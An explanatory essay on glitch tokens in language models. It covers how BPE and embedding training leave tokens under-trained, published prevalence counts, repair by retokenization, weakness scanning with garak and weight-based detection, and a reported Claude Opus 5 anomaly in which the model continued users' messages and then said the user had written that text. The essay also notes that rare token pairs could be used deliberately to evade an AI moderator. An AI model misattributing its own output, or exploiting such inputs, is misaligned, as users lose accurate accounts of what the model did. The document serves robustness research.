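# What glitch tokens reveal about language model robustness and interpretability

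## What are glitch tokens, and what causes them?

Glitch tokens are entries in a language model's vocabulary that make the model fail at simple tasks, such as repeating a word back. The clearest cases are strings that rarely appeared in the model's training text. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) first described them, in OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3 models, and *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi et al., 2026) cites reports of them in models as recent as GPT-6. People have since used glitch tokens to argue about how models behave on unfamiliar input, what ordinary tests miss, how well safeguards hold, and whether it is useful to look inside a model. The strength of those arguments depends on what causes the failures, and explaining that starts with how a model receives text.

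### From text to tokens

A language model receives text as tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or a few bytes. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits the text into tokens from a fixed list called the vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 numbered entries, and number 43453 is " SolidGoldMagikarp". The leading space is part of the token. Without it, the tokenizer splits the string into two tokens, "Solid" and "GoldMagikarp".

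Developers usually build a vocabulary by byte-pair encoding, or BPE. Starting with single bytes, BPE counts every adjacent pair of units in a large body of text, adds the most frequent pair to the vocabulary as a new token, and counts again with that token as a unit. Early rounds might join "t" and "h", and then "th" and "e". After tens of thousands of rounds, common words have their own tokens, and so does any odd string that occurred often enough in that text, whether or not it is a word or will ever appear again.

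When a user types something, the tokenizer applies the same merges and passes the model a list of index numbers. The model looks up each number in a table with one row per token. That row, called the token's embedding, is a list of 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2. It is all the information the model gets about the token. Any traces of the token's letters in the embedding come from training, so a model that can spell " cat" learned to do so from text in which the token appeared.

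The rows start out random, and training adjusts them so that tokens with related meanings tend to end up with similar rows. A second table at the end of the model, the output embedding, also has one row per token. The model compares its final internal state with every row of this table to score each token as a candidate for the next one.

### How the tokens came to light

Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins found glitch tokens by accident while on SERI-MATS, a training programme for research on AI alignment. They were developing a way to generate prompts that lead a model to a chosen output, which depends on related tokens having embeddings that lie close together. To check this, they grouped the embeddings with k-means clustering, a standard algorithm that gathers nearby points around a set of centres. They then looked up the token nearest to each centre, expecting it to be typical of its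 group.

The same handful of strange strings came up in run after run: " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan", "cloneembedreportprint". Often a string was nearest to the centre of a group it did not belong to. The researchers first guessed, wrongly, that these tokens had the smallest embeddings. They then guessed that many of them lay close to the centre of all 50,257 token embeddings. This was true in GPT-J, an open model that uses GPT-2's vocabulary, where " SolidGoldMagikarp" lies 0.063 from the centre, compared with about 1.0 for the average token.

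Web searches explained little, so they asked ChatGPT about the strings. It repeated " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute" and " TheNitromeFan" as "182". davinci-instruct-beta, a version of GPT-3, gave odder replies. It answered some requests by saying it couldn't hear the user. When asked to repeat "StreamerBot", it replied "You're a jerk", and it answered " guiActiveUn" with "You are a banana" about half the time. Its answers varied even though they had set the temperature to 0, at which a model always picks its highest-scoring token and should give the same answer every time. They guessed that several tokens had nearly equal scores and that tiny rounding errors changed which one the model picked.

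They then asked the GPT-3 model to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens. Automatic matching, which ignored capitals and quotation marks, showed that it had repeated all but a few thousand correctly. They asked ChatGPT to repeat the remaining tokens in lists of 50, which left 374 problem tokens. They called about 133 of these "truly weird" and the other 241 "merely confused". The confused tokens were fragments that rarely stand alone, and ChatGPT completed them into familiar words, turning "bsite" into "website" and "ysics" into "physics". The line between the groups was a judgement call, and they kept adding tokens to the weird list after publication.

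The post appeared on 5 February 2023. By 14 February, OpenAI seemed to have patched ChatGPT, but the GPT-3 model still malfunctioned in the company's public testing interface.

Models have trouble with glitch tokens because each is a single unfamiliar token, not because the strings look strange. A follow-up test in *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023) supports this. Three smaller models were given a few examples of a string followed by its copy, and then a new string to copy. GPT-J copied all 100 random English words and all 100 nonsense strings of letters and digits, but only 17 of 85 anomalous tokens. GPT-2 small copied 82 of the words, 89 of the nonsense strings and 18 of the anomalous tokens. A nonsense string looks just as strange to a person, but the tokenizer cuts it into short pieces that are familiar to the model.

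### Where the strings came from

In what they called a possible, partial explanation, Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that OpenAI built the vocabulary from raw web text but trained the models on more carefully filtered text. A string could therefore be common in the raw text and nearly absent from the training text. Their evidence was that many of the strings looked as if they came from Reddit threads, game logs and the back-ends of online shops.

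Later investigation confirmed this for many of the tokens. SolidGoldMagikarp, TheNitromeFan, Smartstocks and Adinida are users of r/counting, a Reddit forum whose members count upward one post at a time, and their names appeared repeatedly in the forum's records. "BuyableInstoreAndOnline", "quickShip" and "isSpecialOrderable" occur in the page code of an online clothes shop. The spaceflight game Kerbal Space Program accounts for about ten of the tokens, including " srfN", which comes from its saved files. "PsyNetMessage" comes from logs of the game Rocket League. The token for the Japanese word for "thirty-one" seems to come from an ice cream chain's promotion in a mobile game.

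GPT-3 had another reason for a mismatch, because OpenAI reused GPT-2's vocabulary but trained the new model on a different mixture of text.

BPE also produces under-trained tokens even when the two bodies of text are identical, because it builds long tokens out of shorter ones and keeps the shorter ones in its vocabulary. A commenter under Rumbelow and Watkins' post pointed to " TheNitrome", number 42,089, and " TheNitromeFan", number 42,090. BPE built the second from the first. The tokenizer uses the longer token wherever the full name occurs, so the shorter one gets almost no use. Rumbelow and Watkins found more than a dozen such nested families among the anomalous tokens, including a chain from "reportprint" to "rawdownloadcloneembedreportprint".

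The same commenter counted only 99 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary that never occur in OpenWebText, an open reconstruction of GPT-2's training data. Others, such as " petertodd", occur there very rarely. Tokens can therefore be under-trained to different degrees, and a model may have learned a little about a token that appeared a few times in its training data.

### What training does with an unseen token

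At each training step, the model predicts the next token of some text, and the loss measures its error as the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. The training program then computes the gradient, which shows how a small change to each number in the model would affect the loss, and moves each number slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Press and Wolf (2016), in *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models*, derived how these updates change each row of the two tables. They studied an older kind of network, but the parts of their argument needed here depend only on how the tables connect to the rest of the model, which is the same in GPT-2.

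A token's row in the input table affects the prediction only if the token is in the text that the model is reading. If it isn't, the gradient for that row is exactly zero. The row for a token that never appears in training therefore gets no learning signal and stays close to its random starting value. When somebody later types the token, the rest of the model receives numbers that no training example shaped.

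On the output side every row takes part in every prediction. Call the model's final internal state h and the output row of token k vₖ. The token's score is the product vₖ · h, and its probability is

pₖ = exp(vₖ · h) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ · h)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Because all the scores appear in that sum, raising any wrong token's score takes probability away from the right one. For the token that really came next, the gradient is (pₖ − 1)h, so the training step moves its row towards h. For each of the others it is pₖh, and the step is

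vₖ ← vₖ − η pₖ h

where η is the size of the step. This moves the row away from h.

An ordinary token gets both kinds of push because it is sometimes the right answer, but a token that never appears gets only the second kind. At any given step, h is the same for every row, so two unseen tokens, such as a Reddit username and a shop's variable name, are pushed along the same line throughout training. The pushes differ only in size, because each is scaled by its token's pₖ, which is small for both. The rows therefore drift the same way, and the pushes weaken as the probabilities fall towards zero. *Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models* (2024) calls this the "common enemies effect" and notes that it affects rare tokens most.

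To repeat a token, the model has to read it through a row of the input table that training never updated, then produce it through a row of the output table that training has only adjusted to make the token less likely. This roughly explains the "unspeakable" tokens, but it doesn't predict which wrong word comes out or explain why a reply would be an insult.

GPT-2 uses one table both to represent input tokens and to predict output tokens, an arrangement known as weight tying. Press and Wolf showed that under weight tying, each row gets the sum of the input-side and output-side updates. A token that never appears in training gets no input-side updates, so only the output-side updates change its row. Training has therefore adjusted GPT-2's row for " SolidGoldMagikarp" almost solely to keep the token from being predicted, and the model uses that same row when the token appears in its input.

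Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly the output side dominates such tables in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*. They compared a small open model that ties its input and output tables with a near-twin that keeps them separate. After aligning the tables mathematically, they found that the shared table had a similarity of 0.719 to the twin's output table and 0.525 to its input table, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. They traced the bias to early training, when the output-side gradients are much larger. Most recent models with many billions of parameters, including Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, keep the tables separate, so these gradients don't update the input row of an unseen token.

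The geometry that led to the discovery only partly fits this account. GPT-J has separate input and output tables, and its odd tokens sit in a tight cluster near the centre, as expected if their rows never left their small random starting values. But in GPT-2, which uses one table for both, Rumbelow and Watkins found the tokens near the centre in the small version and about as far from it as possible in XL, the largest. The gradients explain why unseen tokens cluster together, but not why the cluster's position differs between the two versions. Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that different starting values might explain this but did not test it.

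A token's position may still affect whether a model can produce it. The LessWrong post *explaining solidgoldmagikarp by looking at it from random* gives a geometric reason. A row that lies inside the cloud of other rows is a weighted average of them, so its score is the same weighted average of their scores and can't exceed the highest of them. Such a token can never be the model's first choice, whatever text comes before it. The post's claim that glitch tokens lie inside the cloud is a conjecture. The copying test loosely supports it, since GPT-2 XL, whose odd tokens lie at the edge, copied 43 of the 85, while GPT-2 small copied 18. However, XL is also better at copying ordinary words, and a comparison of two models is limited evidence.

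### How common they are

Published counts of glitch tokens differ by a factor of ten or more, mostly because the name covers two different things.

Narrowly defined, a glitch token is an under-trained token that also fails in use. In *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024), Sander Land and Max Bartolo identified candidates from the model's weights, then prompted the model to check whether it could reproduce them. Verified tokens typically made up 0.1–1% of the vocabulary. The 2023 "truly weird" list is in the same range, with 133 of 50,257 tokens, or about 0.3%.

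The broad definition is based only on behaviour. Tang and colleagues tested every token in the vocabularies of ten models by asking each model to repeat the string, spell it character by character, and count its characters. They classify a token as a glitch token if the model fails any of these tasks. By this definition, glitch tokens make up between 11.86% of the vocabulary in Qwen3.8-27B, a 2026 model from Alibaba, and 19.50% in Mistral-7B, an older and smaller model.

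Counting characters is an obvious suspect for the gap, since a model can know a word perfectly well and still miscount its letters. Tang and colleagues checked this in an appendix by sorting the same results under stricter definitions. Dividing their counts by the size of each vocabulary gives these shares:

| Model | Fails repetition | Fails repetition or spelling | Fails any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|
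| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.1% | 12.9% | 17.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 7.8% | 10.5% | 12.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 6.8% | 9.5% | 11.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 9.6% | 13.8% | 19.5% |
| All ten models together | 7.9% | 11.3% | 14.4% |

Tokens that fail only the counting task make up between 15.05% and 29.49% of each model's total, so dropping that task narrows the gap slightly. The repetition task alone still flags 146,079 of the 265,098 tokens, about 8% of the combined vocabularies and many times the narrow figure.

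The rest of the gap probably comes from how the two groups tested. Land and Bartolo prompted only the tokens whose weights already looked suspicious, while Tang and colleagues prompted every token and required a byte-for-byte match. Under that rule, a token fails if the model changes a capital letter or completes a fragment into the whole word. Such fragments made up most of the problem tokens in 2023, when Rumbelow and Watkins set them aside as merely confused.

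The two Llama models also suggest that much of the broad count has little to do with missing training data. They share a vocabulary and come from the same Meta release, yet the smaller model has 22,026 glitch tokens and the larger has 15,878. The difference is sharpest in counting, the only task that 5,447 tokens fail in the smaller model and 2,390 fail in the larger. Tang and colleagues argue that such failures are largely a property of the particular token, because at least 80% of each vocabulary passes the counting task. That is a reasonable point, but a token that the larger model handles without trouble is probably not one that training left out. The broad rate is best read as the share of tokens that a given model handles unreliably, whatever the cause, and the narrow rate as an estimate of how often the fault behind " SolidGoldMagikarp" occurs.

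## Do glitch tokens show that language models are brittle on unfamiliar input?

The argument that glitch tokens matter for AI safety starts with users' expectations. Language models usually reply so much like people that users come to expect human reactions from them. Yet a single unfamiliar token can make the same model insult the user or tell them they are a banana, whereas a person who sees an unknown written symbol asks what it is or reads past it.

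The comparison is a little unfair, because a person can break a strange symbol into lines and curves, while a model receives a token as an indivisible unit. People who gain sight or hearing late in life are perhaps a closer match, and they don't start talking nonsense either.

Glitch tokens are relevant to AI risk because they raise the problem of out-of-distribution input, meaning input unlike what the model met in training. Developers can train and check a model on only a sample of the situations it will face, and many of the dangers that alignment researchers discuss would first appear outside that sample. For example, a trained model might become a mesa-optimizer, pursuing a goal of its own that matches the intended one throughout training but diverges from it in a new situation. Before February 2023, the banana reply would have sounded as far-fetched as this does to sceptics. The reply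 seems unsurprising now that its cause is known, but that may be hindsight, and other failures could be just as hard to foresee even if they look obvious afterwards.

The hindsight point is the strongest part of the argument, and the comparison to a mesa-optimizer is the weakest. A mesa-optimizer would be dangerous because it stays competent while pursuing the wrong goal, whereas a model that can't repeat a Reddit username has lost competence. Glitch tokens are evidence that behaviour on unfamiliar input is hard to predict, but they are very little evidence of what a capable system would aim for on such input.

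Rumbelow and Watkins drew broad lessons from glitch tokens in Vice's *ChatGPT Can Be Broken by Entering These Strange Words* (2023). Rumbelow said that unseen tokens didn't fully explain how strange the replies were. Her larger concern was making models reliable everywhere, so that they don't do something unexpected and dangerous in odd situations. Watkins thought a patch would leave the root problem in place, and hoped the episode would persuade people to slow AI development down. Glitch tokens alone don't provide enough support for slowing down, and someone less worried could point out that OpenAI seems to have patched ChatGPT quickly.

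### The case for a minor bug

One reply is that glitch tokens have a known, mundane and largely fixable cause. The origins of individual tokens are certainly mundane. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo examined a model whose tokenizer data was public and traced several long under-trained tokens to a single document, which repeated dummy Latin to show how long a Java variable name can be. Others, including "Ostschwizertütsch", came from a file of Wordle solutions sorted by dialect. Elsewhere they found "nConsequently" and "nInterestingly", which probably come from a program that mishandled line breaks. One model had very few tokens that met their strict test for under-training, so it is possible to build a vocabulary with almost no under-trained tokens.

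*Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (2026) treats the problem as more serious and calls under-trained tokens "silent failures" that people rarely identify. It also raises the concern that developers fix the vocabulary before training, so any junk in it stays through deployment. Both views can be right, since a mundane fault can keep causing problems if nobody looks for it.

People disagree about what glitch token failures show. One view is that they reveal little about robustness, because an under-trained token gives the model something close to noise, and any system fails on noise. The other is that the strange replies show how models handle unfamiliar input in general. One way to test this is to give a model the same string in a different form.

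### Repairing the input and leaving the model alone

Tang and colleagues did this through retokenization, feeding the model the same text cut into different tokens. They first deleted the merge rule that creates each glitch token, so that the tokenizer produces its two parts instead. In Llama-3.1-8B, this fixed 36.82% of the glitch tokens but made 9.73% of the ordinary tokens fail, so the overall share of glitch tokens rose from 17.17% to 18.91%.

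Deleting the tokens caused damage because the tokenizer builds longer words from them. In Qwen3.8-27B, removing "rastructure" stopped the tokenizer from assembling "Infrastructure", a normal token. It split the word into three pieces instead, and the model then failed at least one of the repetition, spelling and counting tasks on it.

GlitchPatch, their own method, leaves the merge rules alone and swaps a glitch token only where it turns up in the finished list of tokens. A search program looks for other ways to spell out the token's bytes, using only tokens that passed all three tasks. It ranks these candidates by a cheap estimate and tries the best eight in full prompts. Each candidate gets a score:

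U = N_fix / 12 − 2 · N_reg / m₊ − 0.02 · Δ / 8

Here N_fix is the number of prompts, out of 12, that the model fails with the original token but passes with the replacement. N_reg is the number it passes with the original but fails with the replacement, m₊ is the total it passes with the original, and Δ is the number of tokens the replacement adds. Breaking a prompt therefore lowers the score by at least twice as much as fixing one raises it. The program keeps the best candidate if it scores above 0.05 and passes three separate checks and four further prompts that weren't used to choose it.

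Across ten models, GlitchPatch repaired an average of 85.10% of the broadly defined glitch tokens, ranging from 80.50% to 91.04% (Llama-3.1-70B). The average was 82.24% for tokens that had failed the repetition task. Tang and colleagues measured this with new prompts and left the models' weights unchanged. The models could evidently already repeat, spell and count most of these strings, but the original token prevented them from doing so. Most of the failures therefore come from how the tokenizer encodes the string, which favours the view that glitch tokens do not show general brittleness on unfamiliar input.

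The difficulty of the repair, however, suggests that the models are brittle. If they handled these strings reliably, almost any division into familiar pieces should have worked. Tang and colleagues replaced each glitch token with the two parts it was built from, leaving other words unchanged, and this fixed only 38–44% of the tokens in the three models where they tried it. Splitting the string into single characters or bytes fixed about half at best. In Qwen3.8-27B, trying only the top-ranked candidate encoding fixed 71.83%, while trying eight fixed 87.50%, so some of GlitchPatch's success comes from trying several encodings and keeping one that works.

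The failures in current models also look much less strange than those of 2023. Tang and colleagues' main example is "fortawesome", a single token. The model described an icon library when asked about "fort awesome", with a space, but a game about building forts when the space was removed. After GlitchPatch replaced the token, the model gave the relevant answer. A user who didn't know the library might well have believed the wrong answer.

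Such errors also occur in practical tasks. Tang and colleagues sampled 2,000 glitch tokens from each of five models and tested the models on three tasks: answering a question about something whose name contains the token, copying a sentence that includes it, and completing code that uses it as a name. The models failed at least one task on 70.7% of the tokens.

| Task | Accuracy before repair | Accuracy after repair |
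|---|---|---|
| Question about a named thing | 43.7% | 69.3% |
| Exact copy of a sentence | 39.5% | 65.7% |
| Code completion | 52.6% | 68.3% |
| Mean | 45.2% | 67.8% |

Nearly a third of the attempts still failed after repair. Without the same figures for ordinary tokens, it is hard to tell how many of these failures are leftover glitches and how many are mistakes the models would make with any obscure name.

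The errors seem to be mostly confined to the glitch token itself. In another test, Tang and colleagues put glitch tokens into ordinary sentences and asked three models about the words around them. The unrepaired models got 89.4% of these questions right, and repairing them with GlitchPatch changed no model's score by more than 0.2 percentage points. Apparently, a model that garbles one name can still read the rest of the sentence, so a single unfamiliar token doesn't make it fail altogether.

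### Familiar pieces in unfamiliar arrangements

A tokenizer always splits a given text the same way, so a model is trained on only one of the many possible divisions. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly split the questions from 20 benchmarks into smaller tokens than usual and gave them to three instruction-tuned models. Qwen-2.5-7B kept 93.4% of its normal performance, Llama-3.1-8B 87.7% and OLMo-2-7B 73.1%. When every character was its own token, the figures were 90.8%, 79.4% and 62.0%.

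These results are much better than we would expect if unfamiliarity alone broke language models. Some unfamiliar divisions even improved accuracy. Llama's accuracy at adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2% when Zheng and colleagues grouped the digits in threes from the right, as people do, instead of from the left. But some results were much worse than the average. OLMo's accuracy on one set of science questions fell by 37.4 percentage points from its usual 77%.

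"Infrastructure" failed in Tang and colleagues' test after a similar cut, but that test required perfect spelling and counting. A benchmark question provides context, so a model can often answer it with only a rough idea of each word.

The study traces this tolerance to instruction training. Base models, which are trained to continue text but not to follow instructions, gave garbled replies to the same input. One answered a request for a recipe with "I aam glade tio hear". The base version of Llama-3.1-8B could still recognize most of the oddly cut words, repeating 90.8% of them correctly, about as many as the instruction-trained version. But neither version could tell an odd cut from a real spelling mistake. Zheng and colleagues argue that a base model treats the text as full of typos and continues in the same style, while an instruction-trained model has learned to write fluently whatever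 the user's message looks like.

To find out which part of the training mattered, the researchers trained their own small Llama model and changed one thing at a time. With the usual markers between the user's message and the reply, 78.6% of the words the model wrote were common English words, compared with 7% without the markers. The model's tolerance for strange input therefore depended on treating the user's message as text written by someone else.

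*Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2024) identifies combinations of familiar tokens that models can't handle. Computers store an English letter as one byte but a Chinese character as three, and byte-level BPE merges bytes without regard to where characters begin and end, so some tokens start or stop partway through a character. Llama 3.1 has 1,224 of them. Such a token has no definite meaning until an adjacent token completes the character, and in training it appears next to only a few different tokens.

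Jang and colleagues joined such tokens into pairs that form valid text but mix writing systems, and so almost never occur. One pair spells "ट能", a letter from the Devanagari script used for Hindi followed by a Chinese character. The tokenizer splits this string inside the first character. When they asked Qwen2.5 what the string meant, it replied about a different symbol. To avoid failures caused by under-training, they estimated from each model's weights how well it had learned every token, and used only the better-learned half of the vocabulary. They counted a pair as a failure only if the model couldn't reproduce it under any of four prompts.

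| Model | Odd pairs of incomplete tokens | Similar pairs of complete tokens | The same odd strings, cut between characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 48% | 0% | 5% |
| EXAONE 3.0 | 77% | 20% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 | 33% | 0% | 12% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 73% | 1% | 1% |
| Command-R | 49% | 8% | 55% |

The tokenizer never produces the divisions in the last column, so they are unfamiliar to the model too. They also give it more tokens to reproduce, yet they cut failures sharply in three models and by about a third in EXAONE. Command-R was the exception, and Jang and colleagues couldn't explain why.

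So models cope with many new arrangements of tokens when each token means something by itself, but often fail when a token depends on its neighbour for meaning and the two have rarely appeared together. This weakens the general claim that unfamiliar input makes models brittle. It also weakens the claim that under-trained tokens are the whole problem, because the tokens that Jang and colleagues paired appeared well trained. They chose the pairs to cause failures, and hardly anybody would type one by accident, but somebody might use one deliberately, for instance in a username that an AI moderator can't reproduce.

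### The Claude Opus 5 anomaly

From 27 July 2026, posts on X described Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic had just released, sometimes continuing a user's message instead of answering it. One widely shared trigger was "see the below" followed by a long dash. Hruss (2026), in *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, at first thought the replies were other users' prompts, then decided that Claude was acting like a base model and finishing what looked like an incomplete message. When asked why it had written the text, Claude consistently said that the user had written it.

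*What Claude Saw Below* (2026), an essay by a researcher who studies delusions linked to AI use, describes several hundred such replies. In some, Claude wrote as if it were the researcher, sleepless and manic, though the style didn't match the researcher's own. In others, Claude declared that it was conscious, or that it had no inner life at all. The researcher argues against the theory that private data had leaked, because the text was full of Claude's stock phrases and included details from the researcher's own life. The researcher also warns against reading the replies as Claude's hidden self, since they contradicted one another. That warning is fair, as the replies showed a text predictor with no fixed character.

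The best measurements come from *I sent Claude Opus 5 "- – -" and it wrote me 5k tokens about a cartographer*, a post on the blog Austin's Nerdy Things (2026). The blogger made 649 calls to Claude Opus 5 through Amazon's cloud service and 720 through Anthropic's own, spread over many small tests. A message of three hyphens, which Markdown turns into a dividing line, often produced an essay or a short story. Ten identical calls produced replies ranging from 17 to 4,867 tokens. Two hyphens, which have no such function, produced a polite note that the message looked empty.

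Another test supports the idea that Claude was continuing the user's text. The blogger sent the opening of a web page's settings block, ending with the word "post". Claude's replies began with "_id:" or "_title:", which complete the setting names "post_id" and "post_title". When an ordinary sentence broke off in the middle of a word, Claude recognized the interruption all 12 times.

The blogger then varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer puts before a conversation. These are the results for the three hyphens on Anthropic's service:

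| Set-up | Replies that were documents |
|---|---|
| No system prompt | 7–10 of 12 |
| No system prompt, but Claude could reason before replying | 10 of 12 |
| "You are a helpful assistant." | 9 of 12 |
| The same sentence, and Claude could reason before replying | 1 of 12 |
| A prompt stating that Claude is chatting with a user | 0 of 24 |

The samples are small, and zero out of 24 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 12%. Claude Opus 5 also ran the tests and drafted the analysis itself, and the blogger dropped two findings after a second model reviewed the work. Even so, the gap between the first and last rows is too wide to attribute to chance. Hruss and the essay's researcher both produced the effect in Claude's own app with the dangling phrase, so the blogger went too far in concluding that ordinary chatbots were safe from it. Other users couldn't reproduce it there, even after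 30 attempts.

The effect of the system prompt fits well with what Zheng and colleagues found. Their models handled strange input only when they had been trained to keep the user's text separate from their own, and Claude seems to have failed to keep the two separate when a message contained almost nothing to answer. Nobody has confirmed this explanation, and Anthropic had made no public comment as of early August. The essay's researcher could no longer trigger the behaviour reliably in Opus 5 after 2 August, perhaps because Anthropic had patched it.

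Tang and colleagues cite Hruss's post as evidence that glitch tokens persist in Claude Opus 5, but nobody has identified an under-trained token behind the anomaly. Such a token is an unlikely cause, because dividing lines and the words "see the below" are common in ordinary text. The three hyphens also caused no trouble once a system prompt mentioned a user, and a system prompt doesn't change a token's embedding. For GPT-6, they cite a user's bug report about endless repetition, which doesn't establish a token fault either. Their own tests of 2026 models such as Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4 are better evidence that glitch tokens persist, though Tang and colleagues used the broad definition.

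The problem with " SolidGoldMagikarp" was therefore a quirk of old tokenizers, but it would be wrong to expect better vocabularies to end bizarre replies. In 2026, Claude Opus 5 produced them from some of the most ordinary strings on the web. Three hyphens, for example, could make it go back to continuing text. The explanation again seemed obvious only afterwards, even though everyone in the field knew before Anthropic released the model that language models begin as programs that continue text.

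## Why did ordinary testing miss the flaw, and what did looking inside the model add?

OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, and researchers tested it and its successors for four years without reporting glitch tokens. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) described the failure as "previously undocumented" in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*. They came across it while studying embeddings, so the episode became an argument for interpretability, the study of a model's weights and internal activity. That argument depends on whether ordinary tests could have caught the flaw, and on how much researchers learned from the model's internals that they could not have learned from prompting.

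### What a benchmark measures

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, most of them in ordinary language. Tokens end up under-trained because they are rare in ordinary language, so a vocabulary can contain thousands of them that hardly ever appear in a benchmark.

Tang and colleagues measured how rarely benchmark questions contain glitch tokens. They ran ten models on four benchmarks, and only 595 of the 31,640 attempts (1.9%) involved a question containing a glitch token, even by their broad definition. Their repair tool, GlitchPatch, had a replacement for the token in 489 of those attempts. Using the replacements corrected five wrong answers and made two right answers wrong. The models' mean score rose by 0.008 percentage points, too little to notice.

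| Benchmark | Attempts with a glitch token | Accuracy on all questions | Accuracy on repaired questions, before | Accuracy on repaired questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 2.7% | 57.2% | 57.9% | 57.9% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 1.4% | 81.3% | 75.4% | 77.1% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.6% | 84.7% | 73.5% | 75.5% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 7.6% | 60.1% | 69.3% | 69.3% |

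One interpretation is that benchmarks miss the flaw, since models often fail at practical tasks that depend on a glitch token. The other is that the flaw rarely matters on benchmark questions, because a question can mention an odd name that has no bearing on the answer.

The results in the table support the second interpretation, at least for these benchmarks. Programming questions contained the most glitch tokens, yet repairing those tokens changed no outcomes. The models did worse than usual on the affected science and mathematics questions, but repair closed little of the gap, so those questions were probably harder for other reasons. Based on the five answers that repair corrected, glitch tokens spoiled about one benchmark answer in 6,000, or slightly more, since GlitchPatch can't repair every token.

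That estimate is fair for someone who asks typical questions, but it understates the risk for a company whose product name is a glitch token, because its customers could get a wrong answer every time they ask about the product. Catching this kind of fault requires a test that samples from the model's vocabulary instead of from ordinary text.

### A test built from the 2023 list

garak, an open-source program that scans language models for weaknesses, includes a test for glitch tokens. It takes strings from a fixed list and asks the model to repeat each one, using six slightly different wordings. The list includes " SolidGoldMagikarp", "StreamerBot" and the variable names from the online clothes shop, and the documentation links to Rumbelow and Watkins' post. The test comes in a full version and a faster one with 100 strings, and both are off by default.

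A model with a different vocabulary will probably pass because its tokenizer splits " SolidGoldMagikarp" into familiar pieces that the model can repeat. Passing shows that the model doesn't share GPT-2's fault, but it could still have glitch tokens of its own. garak's documentation claims only that models "using the same tokenizer" are unlikely to be able to repeat the strings.

Even models with the same tokenizer differ in which tokens are under-trained. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo confirmed 49 under-trained tokens in GPT-2 Medium, 67 in GPT-2 XL, 103 in Microsoft's Phi-2 and 200 in GPT-J, all of which use GPT-2's tokenizer. " SolidGoldMagikarp" was among the confirmed tokens in Phi-2 and GPT-J but not in GPT-2 itself.

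Newer lists go out of date too. Land and Bartolo picked suspicious strings such as "CandidateFaciNum" from Claude 2's tokenizer. Some caused errors in Claude 2.1, but none worked on the Claude 3 models, apparently because Anthropic had changed the tokenizer. A list stays useful when developers reuse a vocabulary. For example, " ForCanBeConverted" comes from the tokenizer for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and was also under-trained in Llama 3, Qwen1.5 and StableLM2, whose developers built on that tokenizer. A scanner needs a new list for each vocabulary, and preferably for each model.

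### Finding suspects in the weights

Land and Bartolo designed a method that produces such a list automatically. It ranks tokens by how untrained their rows in the embedding tables look, then prompts the model with the most suspicious ones.

For models with separate input and output tables, the method uses the size of the token's row in the input table (the square root of the sum of its squared numbers). Many developers train with weight decay, which shrinks a model's numbers slightly at every step. When a token appears in the training text, its row also gets updates that counteract the shrinkage. An unseen token's row only shrinks, so it ends up close to zero. Without weight decay on the table, the row keeps its starting size, which is usually also small.

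For models with a single shared table, the method uses direction. Training pushes the output rows of all unseen tokens the same way, so a row that points in that direction is suspect. To find the direction, Land and Bartolo took tokens that they knew to be unused, such as placeholders reserved for later additions, and averaged their rows:

u = (1/n) Σᵢ vᵢ

where the sum runs over the n unused tokens and vᵢ is the output row of token i. They then calculated the cosine distance between this reference and the row of every token k:

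dₖ = 1 − (vₖ · u) / (‖vₖ‖ ‖u‖)

The bars stand for the size of a row. The distance is 0 if a row points exactly along the reference direction and 1 if it is at right angles to it. Land and Bartolo also tried versions that first removed what all the rows had in common, but these did no better overall.

They tested the most suspicious 2% of tokens with three repetitive prompts. One prompt describes a device that repeats its input exactly, then shows it repeating the same token over and over. If that token is an ordinary one, the model will almost certainly predict it again. If the model gave a token a probability below 1% under all three prompts, they counted the suspicion as confirmed.

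To test the ranking, they ran the prompts on all 49,575 eligible tokens of OLMo v1.7, an open model with public training data. The check confirmed 191 failures, and 175 of them were among the 993 tokens ranked most suspicious. Prompting only those 993, about 2% of the total, would therefore have found 92% of the failures. The scores also correlated closely with how often each token occurred in the training data. But the other 818 suspects passed, so a high rank is a reason to test a token but doesn't prove that it fails.

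The method also depends on details that developers often don't publish. The first version of OLMo had no weight decay, so row sizes didn't identify its unused tokens. The direction measure requires known unused tokens as a reference. The prompts also make repetition so easy that a token can pass them and still cause errors in normal use.

Examining tokenizers and weights together also exposed faults that prompting couldn't reveal. Cohere, where Land and Bartolo worked, had manually added more than 1,400 emoji tokens to its Command R models. The tokenizer never produces them from text and, judging by their weights, they are untrained. They can't cause a wrong answer, but they waste space in the vocabulary. Land and Bartolo traced some other odd tokens to an open-source program for extracting text from Wikipedia. The program turned pictures of the English flag into emoji, and its maintainers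 released a fix that Land and Bartolo submitted.

### Watching the model process a token

In *GlitchProber*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2024) recorded a model's activity after the embedding, as it processed a prompt. They measured its attention weights, which control how much it draws on each earlier token, and the activity of its MLP blocks, which process each position separately. In a Llama 2 chat model, the MLP values for ordinary tokens formed a tight cluster, while those for glitch tokens were scattered. The differences were largest in the later layers, from about the 19th of 32 onwards.

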